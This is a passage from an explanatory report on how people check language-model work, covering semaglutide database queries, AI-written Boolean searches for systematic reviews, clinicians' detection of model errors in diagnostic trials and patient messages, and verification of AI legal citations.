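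| Sample records | A few patients whom the query counted and a few whom it narrowly excluded | A code does not mean what its name suggests |
| Missing data | The latest update and patient count for each practice, and the share of blank fields | One practice's records failed to load |

The pharmacist can check the interpretation, time window and denominator, but checking the code list and missing data may take someone who knows how the practices record prescriptions. No study has measured how many errors a reviewer would catch with all seven items, but each one gives the reviewer information that the final count does not.

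The sample has to include people whom the query left out. If the query misses the tablets, all 205 patients on the list still belong there, so checking them will never reveal the problem. Only 35 of the 3,795 people with diabetes whom the query did not count should have been counted, so a random sample of 20 from that group would contain none of them about 83% of the time. A more efficient check is to search the prescription text for "semaglutide", "Ozempic", "Wegovy" and "Rybelsus", and then look at the people with diabetes who appear in that search but not in the count.

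Neither method can find patients whose records failed to load, but a table of patient counts by practice would show a zero where there should be several thousand.

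## Search queries for reviews of medical evidence

Language models also write queries for databases of published research. The most demanding use is the systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a narrow question, selects among them by criteria set in advance and combines their results. Doctors and guideline writers rely on these reviews to choose treatments. *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that a complete review takes 67 weeks on average.

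Suppose a team wants to know whether semaglutide prevents heart attacks in people with type 2 diabetes. It would search PubMed and other databases with a Boolean query, which joins search terms with AND, OR and NOT. A short one might look like this:

`(semaglutide[tiab] OR Ozempic[tiab] OR Wegovy[tiab] OR Rybelsus[tiab]) AND ("Diabetes Mellitus, Type 2"[Mesh] OR "type 2 diabetes"[tiab])`

The first bracket covers the drug and the second covers the disease. A paper has to match at least one term in each. The tag `[tiab]` searches titles and abstracts, while `[Mesh]` searches the standard subject headings attached to each record. The query leaves out heart attacks because an abstract may not mention every outcome the trial measured. Real searches are often many times longer.

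### Why a missed study matters more than an extra one

Missing a study can change a review's conclusion, whereas someone can read and reject an irrelevant record in perhaps a minute. Suppose ten equally large trials have tested a drug, and a serious side effect occurred in 2% of patients in eight of them and 7% in the other two. The average across all ten is 3%, but a search that misses those two trials gives 2%. The finished review would still look complete, because its readers would see only the eight trials that the search found.

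Review teams therefore aim for high recall and accept low precision. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) expresses the resulting reading workload as the number needed to read. If a search returns 1,000 records and 8 are relevant, the team has to read 125 records for each relevant one.

### How specialists write and check a search

Information specialists, librarians trained in this work, can spend weeks on one search. They usually start by dividing the question into concepts and collecting synonyms and subject headings for each. Another method starts from a few studies already known to be relevant and uses statistics to find the terms those studies share. With either method, the specialist runs pilot searches and revises the query.

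A second specialist then reviews the search, ideally before the team runs it, using a six-element checklist called PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies).

| Element | What the second specialist checks | A mistake in the semaglutide search |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of the question | The search covers the right concepts, and no unnecessary ones | It also requires "heart attack", so trials that mention heart attacks only in the full text drop out |
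| Boolean and proximity operators | AND, OR and NOT are in the right places, as are commands that require words to appear near each other | AND between "semaglutide" and "Ozempic" finds only papers that use both names |
| Subject headings | The relevant headings are present and neither too broad nor too narrow | The diabetes heading is missing, so papers with an older name for the disease drop out |
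| Text words | Synonyms, abbreviations and spelling variants are present | "Rybelsus" is missing, so the search loses papers that use only that name |
| Spelling, syntax and line numbers | The database can read the query, and each numbered line of a long search combines the right earlier lines | "Semaglutde" finds nothing |
| Limits and filters | Any restriction by date, language or type of study has a good reason | A five-year limit removes the earliest trials |

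The second specialist needs to know the subject as well as the database because, as with SQL, a reader can see a wrong operator in the query but will notice a missing synonym only if they think of it themselves.

### A result that failed to replicate

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of a model on writing these search queries. In *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?*, they gave ChatGPT the topics of published reviews and ran its queries in PubMed. One of their test sets was the CLEF collection of about 70 medical reviews, which records which papers people judged relevant from the abstract.

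ChatGPT's queries found about 12% to 13% of the relevant papers when the prompt contained only instructions, and 50% when it also included an example of a good query. The queries returned a smaller share of irrelevant papers than the experts' searches did, but missed many more relevant ones. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT compared well with earlier automatic methods.

Staudinger and colleagues tried to reproduce this in 2024 with several GPT models and some open models. They ran each prompt with five or ten random seeds, which control the randomness in a model's output. Their best recall on CLEF was only 15%.

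The 2023 team then reran both studies and traced much of the gap to invalid queries in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 they had replaced malformed queries with new ones from ChatGPT, but the reproduction left out this step. This time software checked that every bracket closed, the operators made sense and PubMed returned between one and a million records. If a query failed, the model generated another, up to 20 times. The three middle rows below use the same prompt, with one example query.

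| Who wrote the query | What happened to invalid queries | Recall on CLEF |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Not applicable | 84% |
| ChatGPT, 2023 study | Researchers removed them and asked again | 50% |
| GPT-3.5, 2024 reproduction | No check | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, 2025 reassessment | Software detected them and asked again | 51% |
| o1, 2025 reassessment, best prompt | Software detected them and asked again | 65% |

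The 2024 figure is still useful because it shows roughly what an application would get if it ran the model's queries without checking them. In Richardson's SQL test, a successful trial run did not indicate whether the query was correct, but here a similar check more than tripled recall because the older models often wrote queries that found nothing.

The studies also disagreed about guided prompts, which build a query from a paper already known to be relevant. On a second collection of 40 search topics, this method reached 52% recall in the 2023 study but only 4% in the reproduction. The 2023 study reported results for the best starting paper for each review, whereas the reproduction picked one at random. A team starting a new review cannot choose the best paper because it doesn't yet know which papers the search should find.

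Wang and colleagues therefore also tried joining the queries from all the known papers with OR. This raised GPT-3.5's recall to 74%, about the same as the experts' 72% on that collection. But average precision fell to 0.02%, or about one relevant paper in 5,000.

OpenAI's o1 had the best recall on CLEF among queries written from the topic alone, at 65%, compared with 84% for the experts' queries. Its queries were about five times as precise as the experts'. For a review with 50 relevant papers, these averages suggest that an expert's search would find 42 of them among about 2,000 records. o1's search would return only about 300 records, saving the team a few days of reading, but it would find 33 of the relevant papers, nine fewer than the expert's.

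The reviews in both collections are freely available online, so some models may have been trained on them, and recall on a new question could be lower.

### How a model's search loses studies

One review in the second collection was about how strongly people's immune systems respond to rabies vaccination. The expert's query found 95% of the relevant papers. Among models given the same prompt, o1's query found 82%, GPT-4o-mini's 62% and GPT-3.5's 3%. The queries from GPT-4 and two other models found none.

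The three queries that found nothing required each paper to be a systematic review or meta-analysis. The review's title contained those words, and the models treated them as part of the topic. But a systematic review needs the original studies, so the filter removed everything the team wanted. A specialist would notice this mistake at once, and anyone else would see from the empty result that something was wrong.

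The papers that o1 missed are a more difficult problem. Its query had correct syntax, a sensible structure and plenty of synonyms, and it found most of the relevant papers. But it also excluded any record without the subject heading for humans. Wang and colleagues don't report how many relevant papers it missed for this reason, but a second specialist doing a PRESS review is meant to question this kind of restriction.

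*Human vs. machine in medical search strategy development* (2025) used the PRESS criteria to compare ChatGPT-4.1's searches with experts' searches on two Cochrane topics. The model translated the questions accurately and handled syntax and operators well, but did considerably worse at choosing subject headings and text words. Two topics are too few to estimate an error rate, but the pattern resembles that of patient database queries, which can have the right logic but an incomplete code list.

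*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) lists similar faults from earlier work. Models left out synonyms and clinical jargon, grouped acronyms wrongly and added date limits without reason. They also omitted the tested filters that specialists use to find randomised trials.

### What later tests found

The broadest evidence comes from a living review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarises its results up to October 2025. The review found 18 studies of 22 search tools. Recall ranged from 0% to 97%, with a median of 17%, and median precision was 7%. Tools that only had to classify a paper's study design had a median recall of 98%.

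Clark and colleagues had reached a similar result from three studies, including the 2023 ChatGPT study. The models missed between 68% and 96% of the relevant papers, with a median of 91%. In one study, designing the searches took people 644 minutes, Perplexity 57 minutes and ChatGPT 5 minutes. But Perplexity missed 82% of the relevant papers and ChatGPT 95%.

These medians come mostly from old models and simple prompts, so they are a poor guide to the best a model can do now. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026) got much better results, even from the older GPT-4o-mini. They divided the job into steps similar to a specialist's. The model first stated the review's objective, then identified the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. It then chose the main concepts, listed keywords for each and joined them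 into a query.

Average recall on 81 reviews was 87%. The search found every included study for 62 reviews and none for three. The paper compares the 87% average with 10% for GPT-4o given a single prompt and 24% for LEADS, a model trained for review work. Those two figures appear to come from earlier work on LEADS, *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, which used more than 10,000 reviews, so they may not be directly comparable with the 87%.

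The 87% figure is probably too optimistic for a new review. Nasser and colleagues excluded reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, which removes many of the broad questions that are hardest to search. The model also inferred each review's objective from its published title and abstract, and an abstract written after the review is finished may describe the studies the search is supposed to find. Nasser and colleagues did not report precision.

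Aggarwal, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Generate Comprehensive, Robust, and Efficient Search Strategies*, used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to write searches for three completed reviews on the EasySLR platform. They reported that the searches found every included study they looked for in PubMed and returned 48% to 73% fewer records than the human searches. After experts removed some of the model's terms, the searches returned 78% to 87% fewer records and still found all of those studies.

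Two of the four researchers work for EasySLR, which sells the platform. The sample of three reviews is also small. If the reviews included 60 studies in total, finding all 60 would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. The model also started from a research question that people had already validated. The experts could keep or remove the model's suggested terms but could not add their own, so they could not supply a synonym that it had overlooked.

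*Exploring ChatGPT’s Potential in Systematic Review Search Strategies* (Kamel, 2026) describes a study in which ten Canadian health librarians each wrote one search with ChatGPT and one without it. Eight preferred to work without it. The published summary includes no recall figures, so we can't tell from it which searches were better.

Canada's Drug Agency listed 51 search tools in 2023 and compared three of the top-ranked ones a year later. Featherstone (2026), in *Evaluating automated or artificial intelligence search tools for evidence synthesis*, reports that they performed inconsistently across the agency specialists' tasks. The agency now uses such tools only for particular tasks or types of project.

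### Agents that revise their own searches

In most of these tests, the model did not receive its search results, so it could not revise the query as an agent or a specialist would. There is still little evidence on how much such revision improves recall in medical searches.

One approach is to train the model on the results of its own searches. In *AutoBool*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning. The model tries many queries, and training favours those that score well. They report that ordinary prompted models reach 10% to 40% recall, while reviews need 80% to 90%. *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to patents.

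If a query returns 8,000 records, an agent can see that most are irrelevant and narrow the search. But when a query returns 150 relevant-looking records and misses ten trials, the results give no sign of the omission. Revising queries based on their results could therefore reduce the number of irrelevant records while lowering recall.

Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they asked nine models to refine the experts' CLEF queries. Precision rose with every model, but recall fell from 84% to between 25% and 71%. The models were not agents and could not see search results, but the experiment shows the risk of asking a model to improve a search that already works.

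When a user asks for a change to a saved search in *ReviewPilot* (2026), a multi-agent system for systematic reviews, the model must keep every term that the request does not mention and state exactly what it changed. These rules make a dropped synonym less likely and easier to notice, but they don't help if the original search lacked the synonym.

A better safeguard is to test the search on papers the team already knows are relevant. If the semaglutide team has 20 such trials, it can give ten to the agent and withhold the other ten. A search that finds only seven of the withheld trials is too narrow. Finding all ten is encouraging but not conclusive, since a search with 74% recall would find all ten about 5% of the time. The known trials are also likely to be the famous ones, which are easier to find.

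### The errors in expert searches

Human searches are a weaker standard than many of these comparisons imply. Checks of published search strategies have found errors in as many as 90% of them. Many of these errors, such as redundant terms, are harmless, but others cause searches to miss studies. The 2026 *AutoBool* paper describes expert queries as often inconsistent and less effective than they could be.

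The experts' searches found 84% of the relevant papers in CLEF and 72% in the second collection. The finished reviews may still have included papers that these searches missed, because review teams usually search several databases and follow up the references in the papers they find. A team would keep these safeguards if it replaced only its PubMed search with a model's query, but would lose them if it relied on that query alone.

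The way researchers score searches can also favour people. In the studies that Clark and colleagues reviewed, the human searches missed 0% of relevant papers because the human reviews defined which papers were relevant. If a model found a good trial that the original team had overlooked, the test would count it as irrelevant. Nobody knows how often this happens. To find out, specialists would have to judge the extra papers without knowing which search had found them.

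Even with these allowances, a recall of 17% or 65% is too low for a search that nobody else checks. The most promising arrangement is for a model to draft the query and a specialist to refine it. Staudinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which automatic queries were worse than those written by people, but improved considerably once people refined them. That research predates ChatGPT, and a current model would probably write a better first draft. The specialist still has to be free to add terms as well as remove them.

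### What authors who use AI have to report

Cochrane, which publishes a leading collection of systematic reviews, supported the RAISE recommendations (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) in a 2025 joint statement with three other review organisations. Review authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They should keep AI under human oversight, be able to show that it does not compromise the review's rigour, and report any use in which it makes or suggests judgements.

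The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Library advises authors to name the AI system, describe how they used it and justify its use. The library refers them to RAISE and to PRISMA 2020, the usual standard for reporting systematic reviews.

In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, criticises the RAISE guidance for setting out what to do but not how to do it. Review teams have no agreed minimum recall for a model's search and no set number of known papers to test it on.

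Authors can at least make the search easy to check by publishing the exact final query, the database and the search date. Another specialist can then review the query against PRESS and run it again without the model. The prompt alone is not enough to repeat the search, because a model may write a different query each time, even with the same settings.

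## How often clinicians catch a model's errors

Rules that require a clinician's signature protect patients only if the clinician notices the model's mistakes. Librarians can check a medical search against a standard checklist and a set of papers it should find, but doctors usually have no equivalent for checking a model's diagnosis, letter or treatment plan.

Expert review can be judged like a medical test. A good reviewer catches most of the wrong outputs, leaves the right ones alone, and takes less time than doing the job from scratch would. Few studies measure all three. Many report only whether doctors did better with a model than without one, a comparison that doesn't separate the quality of the model from the doctor's ability to check it.

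The best-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence or one's own judgement gives reason to reject it. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice.

Most of this research concerns models that only wrote text. The main exception, an AI assistant at a Belgian hospital, also searches the medical literature. In the experiments with written cases, doctors could read the same case description that the model was given. An agent's answer may depend on a database query that the doctor never sees, so doctors would probably catch fewer of an agent's errors than these experiments suggest.

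### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to plant errors in the model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult text recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

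| Outcome | Correct advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases came with sound advice in both groups. If the cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given wrong advice on the other three got the top diagnosis right only about 62% of the time on those cases. Some of them may not have read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model.

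The trial had no group that worked without the model, so it cannot show how much of the loss was automation bias. Some physicians may have replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's wrong one. Others may have failed on a hard case that sound advice would have helped them solve.

In an earlier trial without planted errors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to a text-only model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own. The physicians evidently left much useful advice unused.

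### What radiologists accepted and rejected

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. GPT-4 wrote advice from the same material without calling tools, and the researchers left its own mistakes uncorrected. One group of radiologists got no advice. The other groups got a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

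| Format of the advice | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Right diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Ranked list of five (first diagnosis) | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6–9% |

The ranges depend on whether the model's explanation was also correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, while the other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others.

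The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is uncertain because asking for it also made GPT-4 more accurate, so these radiologists had fewer and different errors to find. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in all of them. The rejection rates for wrong advice are also imprecise because the model was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format.

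Rejecting 6% to 9% of right diagnoses may sound harmless, but right outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of wrong outputs and rejects 8% of right ones, roughly as the best group did. Suppose also that the reviewer replaces every rejected wrong answer with a right one and every rejected right answer with a wrong one. If the model's error rate is e, the error rate after review is

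0.30e + 0.08(1 − e).

For 1,000 outputs, this gives the following.

| Model's error rate | Wrong before review | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 140 | 64 | 124 |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 72 | 102 |
| 5% | 50 | 35 | 76 | 91 |

Once the model's error rate falls below about 10%, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove. A real doctor who doubts a correct answer may instead order a test or ask a colleague, which takes time but need not harm the patient. Still, leaving correct answers alone matters more as models become more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 on its own outperformed every group of radiologists on these cases.

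### Drafted replies to patients

Some health systems use a model to draft replies to the messages that patients send through an online portal. The model only writes text, and the doctor edits the draft and sends it. Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor handled 18 messages with drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PC Med Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the safety implications as serious.

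Evidence is mixed on whether AI-drafted replies to patients save clinicians time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing could offset the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their workload had eased.

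Researchers at Dartmouth College reached a less favourable conclusion in July 2026, finding that AI-drafted replies to patients often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that the team analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors at a rural health system. They also compared real replies with drafts by Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models.

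All these studies concern written drafts, not agents that look things up themselves. Their time figures are hard to interpret without a count of missed errors, because a doctor who replies 20 seconds faster may have received a good draft or read a bad one too quickly.

### When a physician signs off a model's plan

Google's experimental system g-AMIE gives the model a larger share of the work. It interviews the patient by text but may not give the patient a diagnosis or individual advice during the interview. It then writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads the transcript, edits the note, and sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The system divides its work among several model-based agents, which only process and write text and do not query outside records.

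Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, the same actors consulted early-career physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all under the same restrictions as the system. Twenty experienced physicians then oversaw the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews.

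| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the patient message, sometimes after edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Experts rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The same kind of review helped more when people had written the notes, probably because those notes had more room for improvement. Overseers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting the justification for the diagnosis, which may explain some of the harm.

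Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote more.

Errors remained after the physicians' review. Independent experts rated the overseer's decision favourably in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and often thought the notes needed different edits. g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of the recommended next steps, according to an automatic rating. Its interviews covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important. An overseer can notice from the transcript that a question wasn't asked, but needs a follow-up to learn the patient's answer.

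The comparison probably understates the human groups' abilities, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians do not normally take a history by text while avoiding any hint of a diagnosis.

*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes a first study with real patients, conducted with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A hundred adults completed a text conversation with AMIE, which took their history and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with a clinician at an urgent care appointment. The study tested whether this was feasible and safe. It had no comparison group and was not designed to measure how many of the model's errors clinicians catch. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger randomised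 study.

### When the model checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, the model checks the clinicians' work instead. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see the patient and write up the visit. A system called AI Consult reads their entries and comments on the diagnosis or treatment, showing a red alert if it detects something incorrect or harmful. It uses GPT-4o, which receives the record from the clinic's software and writes advice without calling tools.

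*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) studied about 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, then measured outcomes for 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The 16 clinics contributed very unequal proportions of patients to the two groups, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. After adjustment, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

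Experts rated 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although visits with the tool tended to be very slightly longer. The model cost about four cents per patient.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet the clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in 28.4% of cases. Since most of the alerts were sound, the usual mistake was probably to ignore good advice.

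Timing may help explain why these clinicians trusted the model too little while the physicians in Pakistan trusted it too much. A red alert flags a problem with a decision the clinician has already made, perhaps with the patient still in the room, whereas the physicians in Pakistan could read the recommendation before deciding. The two groups also differed in training, setting and task, so this is only a possible explanation.

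### What users report once a system is routine

A hospital might hope to learn about a system's errors from its daily users. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built a feedback button into an assistant that answers questions about patients, summarises their records and drafts notes. Ordinary software supplies the patient's documents to the model, Qwen3-235B, which can also call a tool to search a local collection of medical literature and revise its query after seeing the results.

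Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, report how often people used the button.

| | One-month pilot | Five months of routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
| Negative ratings | 22 | 100 |

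The low number of complaints is weak evidence that errors were rare. Users sent about 20,000 messages during routine use. If only 2% of the answers were wrong, there would have been about 400 errors, four times the number of negative ratings.

Physicians also sometimes gave positive ratings to responses in which they had noticed errors. One gave a thumbs-up but commented that the assistant had not transcribed a surgical procedure accurately. Another rated an answer accurate but noted that its osteoporosis advice did not apply to the patient's drug. When physicians in the pilot gave a reason for a negative rating, they most often chose "omission".

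Griot and colleagues propose sampling conversations at random and using other models to look for unsafe answers. If experts checked 400 random answers and found eight errors, the hospital could estimate the true error rate at about 1% to 4%, which it could not do from 190 ratings by volunteers.

Doctors also describe checking answers without reporting anything. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026 for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Most used ChatGPT, the AI features of the medical reference service Amboss, or Google's AI summaries. Some of these products search for sources, but the interviews did not separate answers based on a search from those a model wrote unaided.

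Twelve trainees said they compared answers with guidelines or standard reference works, and nine relied on their own knowledge to spot mistakes. Six checked the sources the model cited, and six questioned the model further. Twelve had come across invented or contradictory information.

Fourteen participants insisted that the decision remained theirs, but three admitted that an answer had strongly influenced them. Nine described a risk of false security, for example when the model agreed with what they already thought. Several said that recognising an error takes prior knowledge, which makes checking hardest for the questions where a doctor most needs help. One trainee said that a hospital doctor can call a senior colleague, whereas a doctor alone in a practice is more inclined to ask the AI.

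The doctors described what they intend to do, but the interviews did not measure how often they do it. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse when it was wrong.

### Why errors get through

More time alone would probably not solve the problem, even though lack of time is the most obvious explanation. Griot and colleagues suggest that busy clinicians rate an answer only if it is conspicuously wrong or extremely helpful. But the physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per written case, longer than the median consultation at Penda.

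Fluent writing also encourages clinicians to rely on the model. One German trainee said that because the answers are so elaborate, "you tend to rely on it". The radiologists' results are consistent with this. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the explanation contained an error and 90.8% of the time when it did not. Many of them apparently judged the conclusion without checking each step, or saw the error and decided it did not matter. This fits poorly with Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning helped because it let radiologists check the model's work.

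Missing information is harder to notice than a false statement. A draft reply that ignores half of the patient's history can read as well as one that uses all of it, so the doctor has to open the record to tell them apart. Links to sources only help readers check what the system found. The Brussels assistant listed the documents behind each answer, but a physician had to infer from its answers that it seemed to have access to imaging reports and not pathology reports. People who check SQL queries have the same difficulty noticing a missing code.

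### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best evidence for a remedy comes from a trial with much the same design as the one in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with text recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw two kinds of warning. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed an accuracy score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three models from different families.

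Qazi and colleagues report that the physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is a useful gain from a few extra model runs per case. But the physicians received both warnings together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

The ratings may also work less well in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. But models can make the same mistake independently, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong recommendation, which could make automation bias worse. A hospital would need to test the ratings on real mistakes made by its own system.

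Training is a popular proposal for helping clinicians catch errors, and six of the German trainees wanted to see examples of AI errors. In the first trial in Pakistan, clinicians still missed errors after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced how often they missed them.

The timing of advice involves a trade-off. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Many of the German trainees prefer to think before consulting the model. That order probably protects them better from a wrong suggestion, but it may also lead them to dismiss a right one, as the clinical officers at Penda seem to have done.

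Some of the evidence supports review. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning rejected most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, and g-AMIE's overseers removed invented details and added advice to seek more urgent care. A second check also reduced clinicians' errors in Kenya, but there a model was checking the clinicians. None of these studies compared patients who received a model's advice after review with patients who received the same advice unreviewed, so the benefit of a clinician's review to patients remains unmeasured.

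## Checking legal and financial research done by a model

A model's legal research is easier to check than its medical diagnoses, because lawyers have to name the sources for their arguments. In a brief, the written argument that a party files with a court, they cite earlier decisions by name, volume and page, so the judge and the opposing side can look up each one.

### How a legal research agent works

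In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Drozdov, Chen and colleagues gave agents five tools, which let them search the web, search CourtListener (a free database of US court decisions), open web pages, pull passages from documents they had saved, and submit a final answer.

One of the test questions concerned a Virginia haulage company that chose two refrigerated trailers and leased them through a finance company. The compressors failed, and the manufacturer went bankrupt without honouring its warranty. The haulage company stopped paying, and the question was whether it was allowed to. It was not, because Virginia law makes a business that leases equipment this way keep paying once it has accepted the goods, even if they are defective.

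To find this out, an agent might first search for `"finance lease" AND Virginia AND defective`, which could lead it to the statute, and then look for decisions that apply it. Lawyers often call this kind of promise to pay a "hell or high water" clause, so a search for "finance lease" can miss cases that use only that phrase. The agent opens the decisions that look relevant, selects the passages that fit the client's facts, and drafts an argument with a citation for each point.

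Three agents made different mistakes on this question. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls and cited eight genuine sources, but left out one point required for a correct answer. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and covered every point, but cited no authority for any of them. Grok 4.3 used only web searches, never the case database, and earned 76% of the available marks.

### Three errors and the check for each

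A model can cite a case that does not exist, cite a real case that does not support the point, or miss a precedent that the court has to follow.

| Error | How it might look in the trailer case | How a lawyer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The answer cites a Virginia decision on leased trailers that no court ever issued | Look up the citation and compare the case name |
| Real case that does not support the point | The answer cites a decision about consumer leases, which follow different rules | Read the decision, starting at the cited page |
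| Missing controlling case | The answer relies on an old decision and omits a later one from a higher court | Search again with other terms, and trace later decisions that cite the known ones |

Looking up a citation takes a minute or two. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool from the Free Law Project, the charity behind CourtListener. The tool handles one citation at a time, and a version for software developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

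The lawyer has to check that the case name matches the citation number. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The number is real but belongs to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The researchers' test set also contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, so a failed lookup does not prove that a citation was invented.

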